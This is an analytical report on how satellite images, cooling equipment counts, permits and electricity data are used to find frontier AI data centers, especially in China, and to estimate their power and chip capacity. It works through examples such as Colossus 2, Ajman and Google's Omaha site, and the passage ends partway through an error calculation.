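# Satellite imagery, electricity data and power-plant construction as evidence of frontier AI clusters

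## Why large AI clusters leave physical traces

A frontier AI cluster is a set of AI chips, at one site or several linked sites, large enough to train models at or near the state of the art. The largest clusters need as much electricity as a mid-sized city, so their sites have big buildings, rows of cooling units, standby generators, a substation, and sometimes a power plant. Most of this is in the open, where satellites can photograph it. Analysts combine these images with heat measurements and data on power supply to find AI clusters and estimate their size, especially in countries that disclose little about them, mainly China.

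Few other parts of AI development are so exposed. A trained model is a computer file, and the ideas behind it can travel in an engineer's head. By contrast, the Stargate data center that serves OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, occupies an 875-acre site where about 3,000 people were at work in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and much of the public data on these sites comes from it.)

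### From chip to power line

Training builds a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that training a recent frontier language model takes around 10²⁶ calculations. Companies spread these calculations over hundreds of thousands of GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. Inference, running a finished model to answer requests, also needs such chips.

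The chips must exchange data quickly, so builders pack them close together. One standard Nvidia rack, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall. Its processors use more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times the load of a common rack in a data center without AI hardware. GPUs account for only roughly 40% of the power a site takes in at peak. Epoch AI estimates that a server needs 1.53 watts for every watt its GPUs use, because it also contains ordinary processors, memory and connections. Switches and other equipment outside the servers multiply that figure by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by about 1.4, which brings the total to about 2.44 watts for every watt the GPUs use.

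Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat inside the data center, as the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes. Current flows through a chip's circuits, and their resistance turns the electrical energy into heat. The chip does no mechanical work and stores no energy, and the signals that carry its results away contain a negligible amount. A building that draws 100 megawatts (MW) therefore produces about 100 MW of heat, and it grows hotter until heat leaves as fast as electricity arrives.

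In a modern AI data center, liquid coolant absorbs heat as it flows through metal plates mounted on the chips. The coolant passes this heat to a stream of water, which carries it out of the computer rooms. There are two common ways to release the heat outdoors. In an evaporative system, a chiller (a large refrigerator for water) moves the heat into a second loop of water, and a cooling tower evaporates some of that water into the air. An air-cooled chiller instead uses fans to pull outside air over its coils, so it needs no tower.

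The cooling equipment is large because of how much water and air it has to move. Removing 770 MW of heat takes about 18 tonnes of water a second if the water warms by 10°C in the building. With air that warms by the same amount, it takes about 64,000 cubic metres a second. Machines on that scale need open air around them, so they stand beside the building or on its roof.

Some data center designs make the cooling machinery harder to see in images, though the heat still has to be released. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the standard data center of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips grow denser. An operator could also release warm water into a river, where the law allows it.

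The equipment that supplies a cluster's power also leaves physical traces. High-voltage lines carry electricity to a substation, which lowers the voltage for the site. The substation's transformers limit how much grid power the site can take. Where a grid connection would take too long, companies build their own power plants on site, usually with gas turbines, and may connect to the grid later. Most sites also keep diesel generators for outages. The plans for one Amazon data center built for the AI company Anthropic include 238 of them.

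### Measuring power and computing capacity

Two figures for electrical power circulate, and anyone who confuses them can misjudge a site by a third. IT power is the maximum electrical power available to servers and network equipment. Facility power is the maximum for the whole site, including cooling, conversion losses and lighting. Facility power divided by IT power gives the peak PUE, short for power usage effectiveness. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical ratio at around 1.3. For a site with one gigawatt (1,000 MW) of facility power, then:

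IT power = 1,000 MW ÷ 1.3 ≈ 770 MW

The ratio is often an assumption. Epoch AI uses 1.2 for the giant cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence for a site. At those ratios, the same gigawatt would provide about 830 MW or 710 MW of IT power.

Ordinary PUE is the same ratio for energy used over a period, often a year. It tends to be slightly lower than the peak figure because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025.

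Epoch AI estimates that a site's average power consumption is typically 60–80% of its capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A site with 1 GW of facility power would therefore average about 600 to 800 MW. An analyst who estimates capacity by counting chillers and another who calculates average consumption from electricity sales can both be right even if they report different numbers for the same site.

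Analysts usually measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a cluster's theoretical speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision format that most frontier training runs probably use. One H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ such operations a second, so a cluster rated at 2.2 × 10²¹ has about 1.1 million H100e. The unit lets analysts compare the theoretical speed of different chips, but it does not account for how fast the chips communicate or how much of the time their owner keeps them busy.

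### How large the sites have become

In late November 2026, the largest known AI data center was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI put Colossus 2's IT power at 1,246 MW. It had just overtaken Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which ranked first with 1,037 MW to Colossus 2's 946 MW in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), with data to 6 November. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

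| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

The last column, which is simple division, matters for the rest of this report. New Carlisle has about a quarter more power than Abilene but about a fifth less computing capacity. Amazon uses its own Trainium chips at New Carlisle, and computing capacity per megawatt depends on the chip. Outsiders can estimate power better than any other quantity, but to convert it into computing capacity they need to know, or guess well, what hardware is inside.

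The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. The end points alone imply slightly slower growth, since a rise from 237 MW in August 2024 to 1,246 MW in late November 2026 is a doubling every eleven or twelve months. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the end points agree well with that trend. Computing capacity has grown faster than power because chips have improved. Doubling every ten months means growth of about 2.3 times a year, and doubling every seven months means about 3.3 times. The ratio between them, 1.43, is close to the yearly gain of roughly 40% in the energy efficiency of AI hardware given in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

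Developers have planned far more capacity than they have built. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest planned site in Epoch AI's ranking, is projected to have 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers more than 350 publicly announced campuses of over 100 MW. Uptime, which advises the data-center industry, expects developers to build half of them, and half of those to reach their projected power. By that estimate, only about a quarter of the planned power will ever be in active use, which is a good reason to check announcements against physical evidence from the sites.

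### What a rival state would want to know

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year. A country whose sites stop growing will struggle to keep up, unless its engineers link several sites together or get much more out of each chip. The size of a rival's clusters therefore gives a rough idea of what its developers could train now, and the construction under way gives some idea of what they could train next. China attracts this attention partly because it has enough electricity for large clusters. AI data centers drawing 30 gigawatts would use about 2.5% of the power generated in China, 5% in the United States and around 90% in Britain.

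A government that restricts exports of AI chips wants to know whether its rival is building large clusters anyway. Two governments that agreed to limit AI training would each want to check on the other by national technical means, which are methods, such as satellite imaging, that a state can use to monitor another without its permission. Comparing data centers can also show that fear of a rival is exaggerated or that calm is unfounded. A November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. That gap is far larger than the likely error in the estimates, though one pair of sites is not enough to show how the two countries compare in total.

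An intelligence analyst wants to know where a particular site is, how large it is, when it will run, and what it is for. Physical evidence is more useful for answering some of these questions than others.

Location is the easiest thing to establish, at least for large sites. Cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, seen together, distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory. But someone still has to look in the right place. As of early December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Sites below about 100 MW are harder to find, and together they can add up to a lot of capacity.

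The evidence is good enough to rank sites by size but too imprecise to compare sites of similar size. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 500 MW, the true value is therefore likely to be between roughly 360 and 700 MW, with a one-in-five chance that it lies outside that range. That is precise enough to distinguish the site from a 50 MW one, but not to tell whether it is larger than a neighbour estimated at 600 MW.

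Dating a cluster's construction requires repeated images. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* traces that site from the end of February 2025, when land clearing began beside an existing building. By 22 August the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted 119 air-cooled chillers, or roughly 200 MW of cooling. In early September several gas turbines stood across the state border in Mississippi, not yet fully connected. By 19 October the turbines looked connected, and Epoch AI dates the first 239 MW of IT power to about then. An observer who saw the land clearing therefore had nearly eight months' warning, compared with about six weeks for one who first looked in September. Epoch AI also relied on a company filing and on posts by Elon Musk, whose company built the site, and a secretive state would supply neither. Larger projects can generally be spotted further ahead. Among the sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025,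 it took between one and 3.6 years, partly projected, to get from the start of construction to a gigawatt of facility power.

A cluster's purpose is the hardest thing to establish from outside. Announcements and press reports revealed that Anthropic, the software company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, but its chillers would look the same with different tenants. An operator can also divide a site among many training and inference jobs, so a cluster with 1,246 MW of IT power may never run a single training job of that size.

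## Finding a data center in optical satellite images

Optical satellites photograph the ground in reflected visible and near-infrared sunlight. Their images are useful for following a data center whose location an analyst already knows, but much less useful for finding one that nobody has mentioned. This is partly because the cheapest images show little detail, and partly because many other buildings look similar from above.

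### What each resolution shows

Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means finer detail. The European Space Agency's free Sentinel-2 satellite images have a resolution of 10 m, so each pixel averages the light from 100 square metres. The best commercial satellites reach about 30 cm. The cooling-tower fans at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, are 5.5 m across, so each spans about 18 pixels at 30 cm but only about half a pixel in a Sentinel-2 image.

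| Resolution | Pixels across a 5.5 m fan | What an analyst can make out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | about half of one | cleared land, new roads, large roofs |
| 50 cm | 11 | data halls, substations, rows of generators, cooling towers |
| 30 cm | 18 | the smaller fans on individual chillers |

Ten-metre images are detailed enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were finished, and Epoch AI has used them to measure the land area of campuses such as the one in Abilene. *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (2026) found that large warehouse halls are relatively easy to detect at this resolution, although simpler methods confuse their roofs with the paving around them. A data hall should be just as easy to detect, but it would look much like a warehouse.

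An analyst needs images with a resolution of 50 cm or finer to recognise equipment, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* by the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit research group. Seeing the fans on air-cooled chillers takes 30 cm or finer, because they are smaller than those on cooling towers. The extra detail is useful because Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the number of fans on each unit.

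Some of the sharpest published images of American sites come from aircraft. Epoch AI counted 24 fans on each chiller at Abilene in an aerial photograph from the company Vexcel. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) checked buildings against a mosaic of satellite and aerial images with a resolution of 3 cm. A government can close its airspace to such flights, so anyone studying China is limited to the resolution of satellite images.

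The other constraint is how often a usable image is available. The two Sentinel-2 satellites pass over the same land about every five days, but they cannot photograph the ground through cloud. If cloud hides a site on two passes out of three, a usable image arrives once every 15 days on average. The Federation of American Scientists writes that commercial satellites pass often enough that a customer can always buy an image, though cloudy regions remain a problem and recent images are expensive. Free archives such as Google Earth hold mostly older images, taken at irregular intervals. In the Federation's study of a construction site at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, the gaps between the six high-resolution images range from 13 days to six and a half months.

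### Telling a data center from a warehouse or factory

Data halls, like many warehouses, are large buildings with flat or gently sloping roofs, often white or pale to reflect sunlight. At Ajman, a white-roofed rectangular building beside the construction site holds a power station. The useful evidence is mostly around the building. A building with only trucks and loading bays along its edges is probably a warehouse. Epoch AI looks for the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation.

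Cooling equipment usually appears as rectangular units with fans on top, though the fans may be visible only as dark holes. Cooling towers have a few large fans, and air-cooled chillers have many small ones. Warehouses rarely need much cooling, but many other large buildings do. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce international AI agreements, cites a US government survey in which 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

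These figures allow a rough likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose that every AI data center had a cooling tower (many do not). Seeing one would then be this many times more probable at a data center than at another commercial building of similar size:

Large building: 1 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 2.3

Small building: 1 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 33

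Frontier clusters occupy large buildings, but other large buildings can have cooling towers too, so the presence of one is weak evidence. The number of cooling units should be stronger evidence. A hall with long rows of them on the ground beside it is much more unusual than an office block with a couple on its roof. The survey leaves out factories, which are harder to exclude this way because some need large cooling towers for their own processes.

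Rows of backup generators are more useful for telling data centers from factories. A factory may have a substation and cooling towers, but it seldom has enough diesel generators to carry its whole load through an outage, as many data centers do. The generators appear as small, pale boxes without fans, evenly spaced along the hall, sometimes with exhaust stacks. This feature may be becoming less useful for identifying the largest AI sites, because Epoch AI notes that they increasingly have backup capacity well below their peak load.

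A substation indicates a large electrical load, which rules out most warehouses but not an aluminium smelter. In the United States, a substation usually looks like a grey slab with transformers and thin steel frames on it. In China, a rectangular building often covers the equipment, and an analyst has to look for the cables coming out. Operators in hot, dry countries such as the Emirates may also put substations indoors. A substation next to a data hall may serve a neighbour instead, so its position alone does not prove a connection.

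The Federation's description of Colossus, the older SpaceXAI site in Memphis, shows how several features together can identify a data center. The main building's pale, flat roof and large footprint might not be enough to identify it. But the building is surrounded by three substations, gas turbines, rows of generators, cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, a combination no ordinary warehouse would have.

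Scher and Thiergart (2025) are more cautious in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They expect that satellites may struggle to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings, though cooling is the most likely way to do it, and that images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. Their caution about industrial buildings seems right for small sites and for buildings photographed before their equipment arrives. It is less convincing for a finished site of several hundred megawatts, which has a lot of equipment outside.

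Clusters are harder to identify as they get smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that 10,000 H100e draw about 10 MW and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. A field of cooling towers beside such a small building would look odd. At a tenth of that size, operators tend to use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container, and an analyst could not distinguish the equipment outside it from ordinary air conditioning.

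### From a county name to a building

The search usually begins with text. Epoch AI learns of new sites from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media. These sources often give only a city or county, and satellite images then help narrow down the location.

Epoch AI, for example, had read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, but did not know exactly where. Its analysts looked over a large part of the county and noticed a wide area of freshly cleared land. When they zoomed in, they found buildings that could be data centers. They compared these with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana, and the design matched.

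Each step in this search relied on information from outside the new image. The report limited the search to one county, and because Amazon built to a standard design, the Indiana site supplied a pattern to compare with. A site would be harder to find this way if its developer used a new design each time or if nobody had identified the developer's existing sites. When a manual search of the images fails, Epoch AI goes back to documents such as permits and often finds a more precise address.

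A search for one site can also turn up others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Companies tend to build data centers near each other, where land and power are available, so the area around a known site is a sensible place to look for another.

*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* also used images to confirm sites that were already on lists. An address can point to the wrong building on a campus, so the researchers searched the area around each address for a building that could reasonably be a large data center. Some facilities were too new to appear in the available images.

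### Searching a whole country

Madison County covers about 1,900 square kilometres, and China about 9.6 million, roughly 5,000 times as much. Photographing China once would cost about $144 million even at $15 per square kilometre, the lowest price that the Federation of American Scientists gives for commercial images. Images at 10 m resolution are available for free, but no team of people could inspect them all by eye, so searching the whole country depends on whether software can do it.

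The best published test of the recognition step is *Infra-Bench CLS*, by Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026). They assembled 18,756 image tiles, each 600 m square, showing infrastructure such as airports, power plants and data centers around the world. They adapted several large, pre-trained image models to identify what each tile contained. They also divided the globe into blocks 200 km wide and tested the models on different blocks from those used in training.

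They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of tiles labelled "data center" that really were) and recall (the share of real data centers that the model recognised):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best model scored 0.776 out of 1 for data centers, compared with 0.518 for a small network with no pre-training. The best model had been pre-trained on ordinary web images rather than satellite images. Scores for power plants and the different kinds of substation were all below 0.5, partly because the labels were unreliable.

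Guthrie and colleagues also tested radar, which works through cloud and at night. One family of models scored 0.488 for data centers with radar images and 0.714 with optical ones. The comparison puts radar at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers scaled its images differently from the ones the model was trained on. Still, radar looks better suited to filling gaps in the optical record than to replacing it.

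A score of 0.776 at 10 m is impressive, but the task was easier than a real search. Every tile was centred on a piece of known infrastructure, and there was no category for warehouses or factories, the buildings most likely to be mistaken for data centers. The labels came from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers edit, and nobody did a worldwide check of them.

China would fill about 27 million tiles of that size. Suppose it has 1,000 data centers worth finding, and the software detects 78% of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand other tiles. The software would find 780 data centers and raise about 27,000 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct. In Madison County, which has some 5,300 tiles, the same software would raise about five false alarms, which one person could check in an afternoon. The false-alarm rate is an assumption. It would presumably be lower over desert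 and farmland, and higher in industrial districts, where data centers are more likely to be.

Joshua Clymer's 2025 data-center classifier, cited in *How to Catch a GPU*, had more encouraging results. It recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed four, all between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. This supports the idea that big sites look recognisable, but the detection rate doesn't show how many warehouses the classifier would mistake for data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* also acknowledges that its 10,000 H100e threshold for detection rests on this single analysis.

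Software can also look for change instead of a particular shape. *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, a self-published analysis by Janosov, tracked an index of plant greenness in Sentinel-2 images. The index showed a detectable break when construction began at 19 sites, and vegetation fell substantially at 14. Janosov already knew where the data centers were. In a blind search, a new housing estate would produce the same signal, and a data center in the desert might produce none.

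The Federation calls automated detection of data centers "primarily conceptual" at present. That understates the results of the recognition tests, but it is fair for a search of a whole country, because neither Clymer's result nor the score in *Infra-Bench CLS* shows how many false alarms such a search would produce. For now, software could plausibly shorten the list of places for people to check. Baker and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that images would help find hidden data centers, especially in combination with inspections of suspect sites. Without an agreement that allows inspections, analysts have to rely on documents and other remote evidence to settle doubtful cases.

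### The developer's claims at Ajman

Images are much better for checking what a developer says about a known site. On 15 October 2024 Khazna Data Centers, a large Middle Eastern developer, announced a data center at Ajman with 20 halls of 5 MW each. It said work had begun and the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. The Federation of American Scientists compared Khazna's statements with eight images taken between May 2024 and November 2025.

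The claim that work had begun was true. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before Khazna's announcement shows the outline of the site and a dark line across the ground. A sharper image from a month later shows that the line was the start of a paved road. Two fenced construction yards had already appeared by 3 May, more than five months before the announcement.

The images do not support Khazna's next claim, made on 21 April 2025, that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, with bare ground at the eastern end of the building. The Federation concluded that the steel could not have been finished by 21 April. The image was taken 18 days before the statement, which leaves a little room for doubt, but later images remove most of it. On 28 May the builders still appeared to be working on the foundations, laying what were probably concrete slabs over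 a dark base. On 22 August, four months after the claim, the metal frame was only nearing completion, and part of the eastern end still had no frame.

Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the Federation acknowledges. For example, steel that a factory had finished but not yet delivered would not appear in images of the site. The images disprove Khazna's claim only if the phrase has its ordinary meaning, that the building's frame was up.

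In its April update, Khazna also moved the date for the first phase to December 2026, at least 15 months later than the original date. The Federation had reason to find this more realistic, because data centers typically take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning and December 2026 would be 26 months after the announcement. An analyst who knew the usual build time and saw the state of the ground in October 2024 could have doubted the original date immediately.

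### Construction stages and warning time

The Federation divides construction into eight stages: site clearing, planning of the data hall, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning. Images taken before the roof goes on are especially valuable because the foundations may show where rows of racks will stand, which can't be seen from above once the building is covered.

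The Ajman images indicate roughly how much warning each stage provides. The last column is based on Khazna's planned start date for the first phase, mid-December 2026.

| Date of image | What it shows | Warning before operation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | fenced construction yards | 31 months |
| 14 October 2024 | site outline and first groundwork | 26 months |
| 3 April 2025 | unfinished foundations | 20 months |
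| 22 August 2025 | steel frame nearing completion | 16 months |
| 13 November 2025 | roof well advanced | 13 months |

Ajman is fairly small and slow by the standards of frontier clusters. For larger sites, Epoch AI's range of one to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt is a better guide. (The Federation's 18 to 30 months include planning, which leaves no mark on the ground.) An analyst loses some of that time waiting for a usable image:

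Warning time = time from first visible work to operation − delay in noticing it

With a clear image every 15 days, the delay is at most about half a month, so a one-year project would still give more than 11 months' warning. With a gap of six and a half months, the longest between the sharp images of Ajman, the warning could shrink to five and a half months. A 3.6-year project would give about three years' warning even with that gap. Free, frequent 10 m images are therefore very useful for watching a known site, even though they show no equipment.

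Because large sites open in phases, the actual warning can be shorter than these figures suggest. The owner can use the first building long before the whole site reaches a gigawatt, as SpaceXAI did at Colossus 2. Delays can lengthen the warning. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, so an analyst who projected the earlier pace would have expected that phase too soon.

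The length of the warning also depends on when an analyst can tell what the project is. In May 2024 the yards at Ajman could have been for almost anything. The cooling units, generators and substations that distinguish a data center mostly arrive in the seventh of the eight stages. At Colossus 2, an analyst who identified the project only from the chillers visible in August 2025 would have had about two months' warning. An analyst who had heard of it in advance and watched from the first clearing would have had nearly eight months.

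## From cooling equipment to megawatts and chips

The size of a data center's cooling equipment indicates how much power its servers can draw, since nearly all that power becomes heat. Epoch AI has published a method for estimating this power from images and then converting it into a number of chips. The power estimate is fairly reliable, but the chip count depends on knowing the type of chip.

### From fans to megawatts

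The analyst first identifies the type of cooling, because units that look alike from above can remove very different amounts of heat. A cooling tower evaporates water, which carries away far more heat than warming the same amount of air. Epoch AI once applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. The estimate was high enough to reveal the mistake, but a smaller overestimate might have looked plausible.

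The next step is to count the units and the fans on each one, and to measure the fans' diameter and each unit's footprint. If a tower's capacity is proportional to the area of its fans, misjudging the diameter of a 5.5 m fan by one pixel changes the capacity estimate by about 11% with 30 cm pixels and about 19% with 50 cm pixels.

To turn these measurements into cooling capacity, Epoch AI gathered manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products and fitted regressions, formulas that predict one quantity from others on the basis of known examples. The regression for air-cooled chillers predicts capacity from the number of fans, and cooling towers have a separate model. Two formulas then give the power of the site:

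IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also removes. It lies between 1 and the peak PUE. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* gives a rule of thumb that the cooling system uses 60–80% of the electricity that does not go to IT equipment. If only the other 20–40% adds to the heat the cooling has to remove, the overhead at a site with a peak PUE of 1.4 would be between 1.08 and 1.16. It would be higher where a cooling tower also has to remove heat from a chiller's motor.

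A site with 110 MW of cooling capacity and an overhead of 1.1 would have 100 MW of IT power. With a peak PUE of 1.4, its facility power would be 140 MW.

### The Google building in Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates the method with one building at Google's data center in Omaha. An aerial image shows seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5 m fans, and the model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW.

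Epoch AI checked this result against a permit document that gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry convention, every three gallons per minute count as one "cooling tower ton", which removes 15,000 British thermal units (BTU) of heat an hour, or 4,396 watts:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

This looks like an almost perfect match, but it compares one building with two. According to NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft permit document from Nebraska's environmental regulator, the 144,480 gallons are the combined flow of 14 towers in two buildings. Each tower has two cells, and each cell handles 5,160 gallons per minute. One building with seven towers has half the total flow:

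72,240 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 106 MW

Either the model overestimated the building's cooling by a factor of two, or Epoch AI labeled a picture of one building with the figure for both. Either way, the published comparison does not confirm that seven such towers provide 210.5 MW.

The permit figure also depends on how much the water cools in the tower. Three gallons per minute carry 15,000 BTU an hour only if the water cools by 10°F (about 5.6°C). If it cooled by twice as much, the same flow would carry twice the heat, and one building could reject 212 MW after all.

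The backup generators suggest that the first building has 106 MW of cooling rather than 210 MW. NDEE lists 41 large generators for the building and the maximum rate at which each burns fuel. If the engines turn about 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity, together they could supply roughly 120 MW. That would be enough to run a building with 106 MW of cooling through an outage, but far too little for one with 210 MW. Some AI sites have less backup power than their peak load, so this is good evidence but not proof.

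Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, last updated in September 2026, also fits the lower figure. It puts each building at 79 MW of IT power, whereas 210.5 MW of cooling would imply about 190 MW. The chillers may account for the gap between 79 and 106 MW. A cooling tower ton is 15,000 BTU an hour, 3,000 more than an ordinary refrigeration ton, to allow for heat from the chiller's motor. Subtracting that allowance leaves about 85 MW of capacity for heat from the building itself, enough to cover 79 MW of IT power and some electrical losses.

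American permits can also reveal plans for growth. The Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Westwood Solutions LLC*, a notice from July 2026, proposes to let the Omaha site add 24 more two-cell towers. If the new cells match the old ones, they would provide about 360 MW of nominal cooling capacity. An analyst studying a site in a country that keeps such documents secret would lack the flow rates, generator ratings and expansion plans.

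### From megawatts to chips

Two more formulas convert IT power into computing capacity:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100e = total 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The server overhead (1.53 for Nvidia's GB200 system) accounts for the other equipment inside the servers, and the IT overhead (1.14) accounts for the equipment outside them. Multiplied together, they come to about 1.74. Small errors in these overheads have little effect on the estimated number of chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes the calculations behind its separate list of GPU clusters, uses a multiplier of 1.82 for hardware other than the GPUs. Using 1.82 instead of 1.74 would lower the estimate by only about 4%.

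The type of chip matters much more. Companies sometimes disclose it, but Epoch AI usually infers it from estimates of which chips the owner had at the time, assuming that chips go into use one quarter after they are sold. For example, it assumes Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft site operating by the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of two generations of Google's own TPU chips for a Google site operating in the first quarter of 2026. This works because outsiders can estimate what those companies buy or make, so it would work badly for an owner that conceals its purchases.

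The table shows how much this inference matters by comparing the 100 MW site full of B200s with the same site full of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs. The B200 calculation uses a chip power of 1,000 watts, from *Power, Cooling & Energy*, an online chapter on AI hardware, and assumes 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. The Ascend figures come from a projection in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* for a building due to open in 2028, in which 76,000 chips would use 135 MW of IT power and provide 37,000 H100e.

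| | Nvidia B200 | Huawei Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| IT power per chip, with overheads | 1,744 W | 1,776 W |
| Number of chips in 100 MW | 57,000 | 56,000 |
| H100e per chip | 2.27 | 0.49 |
| Computing capacity (H100e) | 130,000 | 27,000 |

The two versions of the site contain almost the same number of chips, but the one with B200s has nearly five times the computing capacity. An analyst who somehow counted every chip in the building, without learning what kind they were, would be hardly any better off. (The B200 result is plausible for a real site. It works out at about 1,300 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,240 at Stargate Abilene.)

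Even an analyst who knows the chip can misread its specifications. Epoch AI warns that Nvidia normally quotes speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the calculations and doubles the figure. Most AI training does not use it, so the analyst has to halve the quoted speed. Nvidia's product names can also mislead. A GB200 contains two B200 GPUs, but when people in the industry write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean 50,000 B200s. Either mistake would make the estimate wrong by a factor of two.

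### How the errors combine

Because each step multiplies or divides the previous result, a percentage error in any step carries through to the final figure. The table starts from the 100 MW site with B200s and changes one assumption at a time.

| Source of error | What might be true | Computing capacity (H100e) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling operating point | capacity is half or double the estimate | 65,000–261,000 | 4.0 |
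| Spare cooling units | five of every seven units could carry the full load | 93,000–130,000 | 1.4 |
| Cooling overhead | anywhere from 1.0 to 1.4, instead of 1.1 | 102,000–143,000 | 1.4 |
| Chip type | Ascend 950DT instead of B200 | 27,000–130,000 | 4.8 |
| Empty racks | 76% of racks in use | 99,000–130,000 | 1.3 |

A cooling unit's operating point is the set of conditions it runs in, such as water temperature, weather and fan speed. Images don't show these conditions directly. Judging by manufacturers' specifications, a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, although Epoch AI reports that it has not seen errors that large in practice.

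Spare cooling units make a site look more powerful than it is. At another data center with seven cooling towers per building, Epoch AI saw water vapour rising from five and judged that the buildings were close to full capacity. If five towers can carry the full load, counting all seven overstates the IT power by 40%. But vapour is easier to see in some weather than in others, so the other two towers may also have been running.

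An error in the PUE mostly affects facility power. The 100 MW site would have a facility power of 120 MW at a PUE of 1.2 or 140 MW at 1.4, Epoch AI's two default values. Air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two, as Epoch AI notes, but the effect on the whole site is smaller. If cooling accounts for 70% of the non-IT power at a site with a PUE of 1.4, chillers that make the cooling system twice as efficient would lower the PUE by only 10%, to 1.26.

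Empty racks also lead to overestimates. For the Horinger site, Epoch AI multiplies the buildings' chip capacity by 76%, the reported occupancy rate for racks in the surrounding development zone. Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier than that average. A site can also have both spare cooling units and empty racks. If five of every seven cooling towers could carry the full load and only 76% of the racks were in use, a site that looked like 100 MW would contain servers for about 54 MW.

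On paper, then, chip type and the operating point are the largest sources of error. In practice chip type dominates, because Epoch AI expects most of its figures for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. To combine this with the uncertainty about the chip, treat the two as independent. The range from 27,000 to 130,000 H100e extends a factor of 2.18 either side of its midpoint, which is about 60,000 when measured in ratios. Independent factors combine through the squares of their logarithms:

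√[(ln 1.4)² + (ln 2.18)²] ≈ 0.85, and e^0.85 ≈ 2.3

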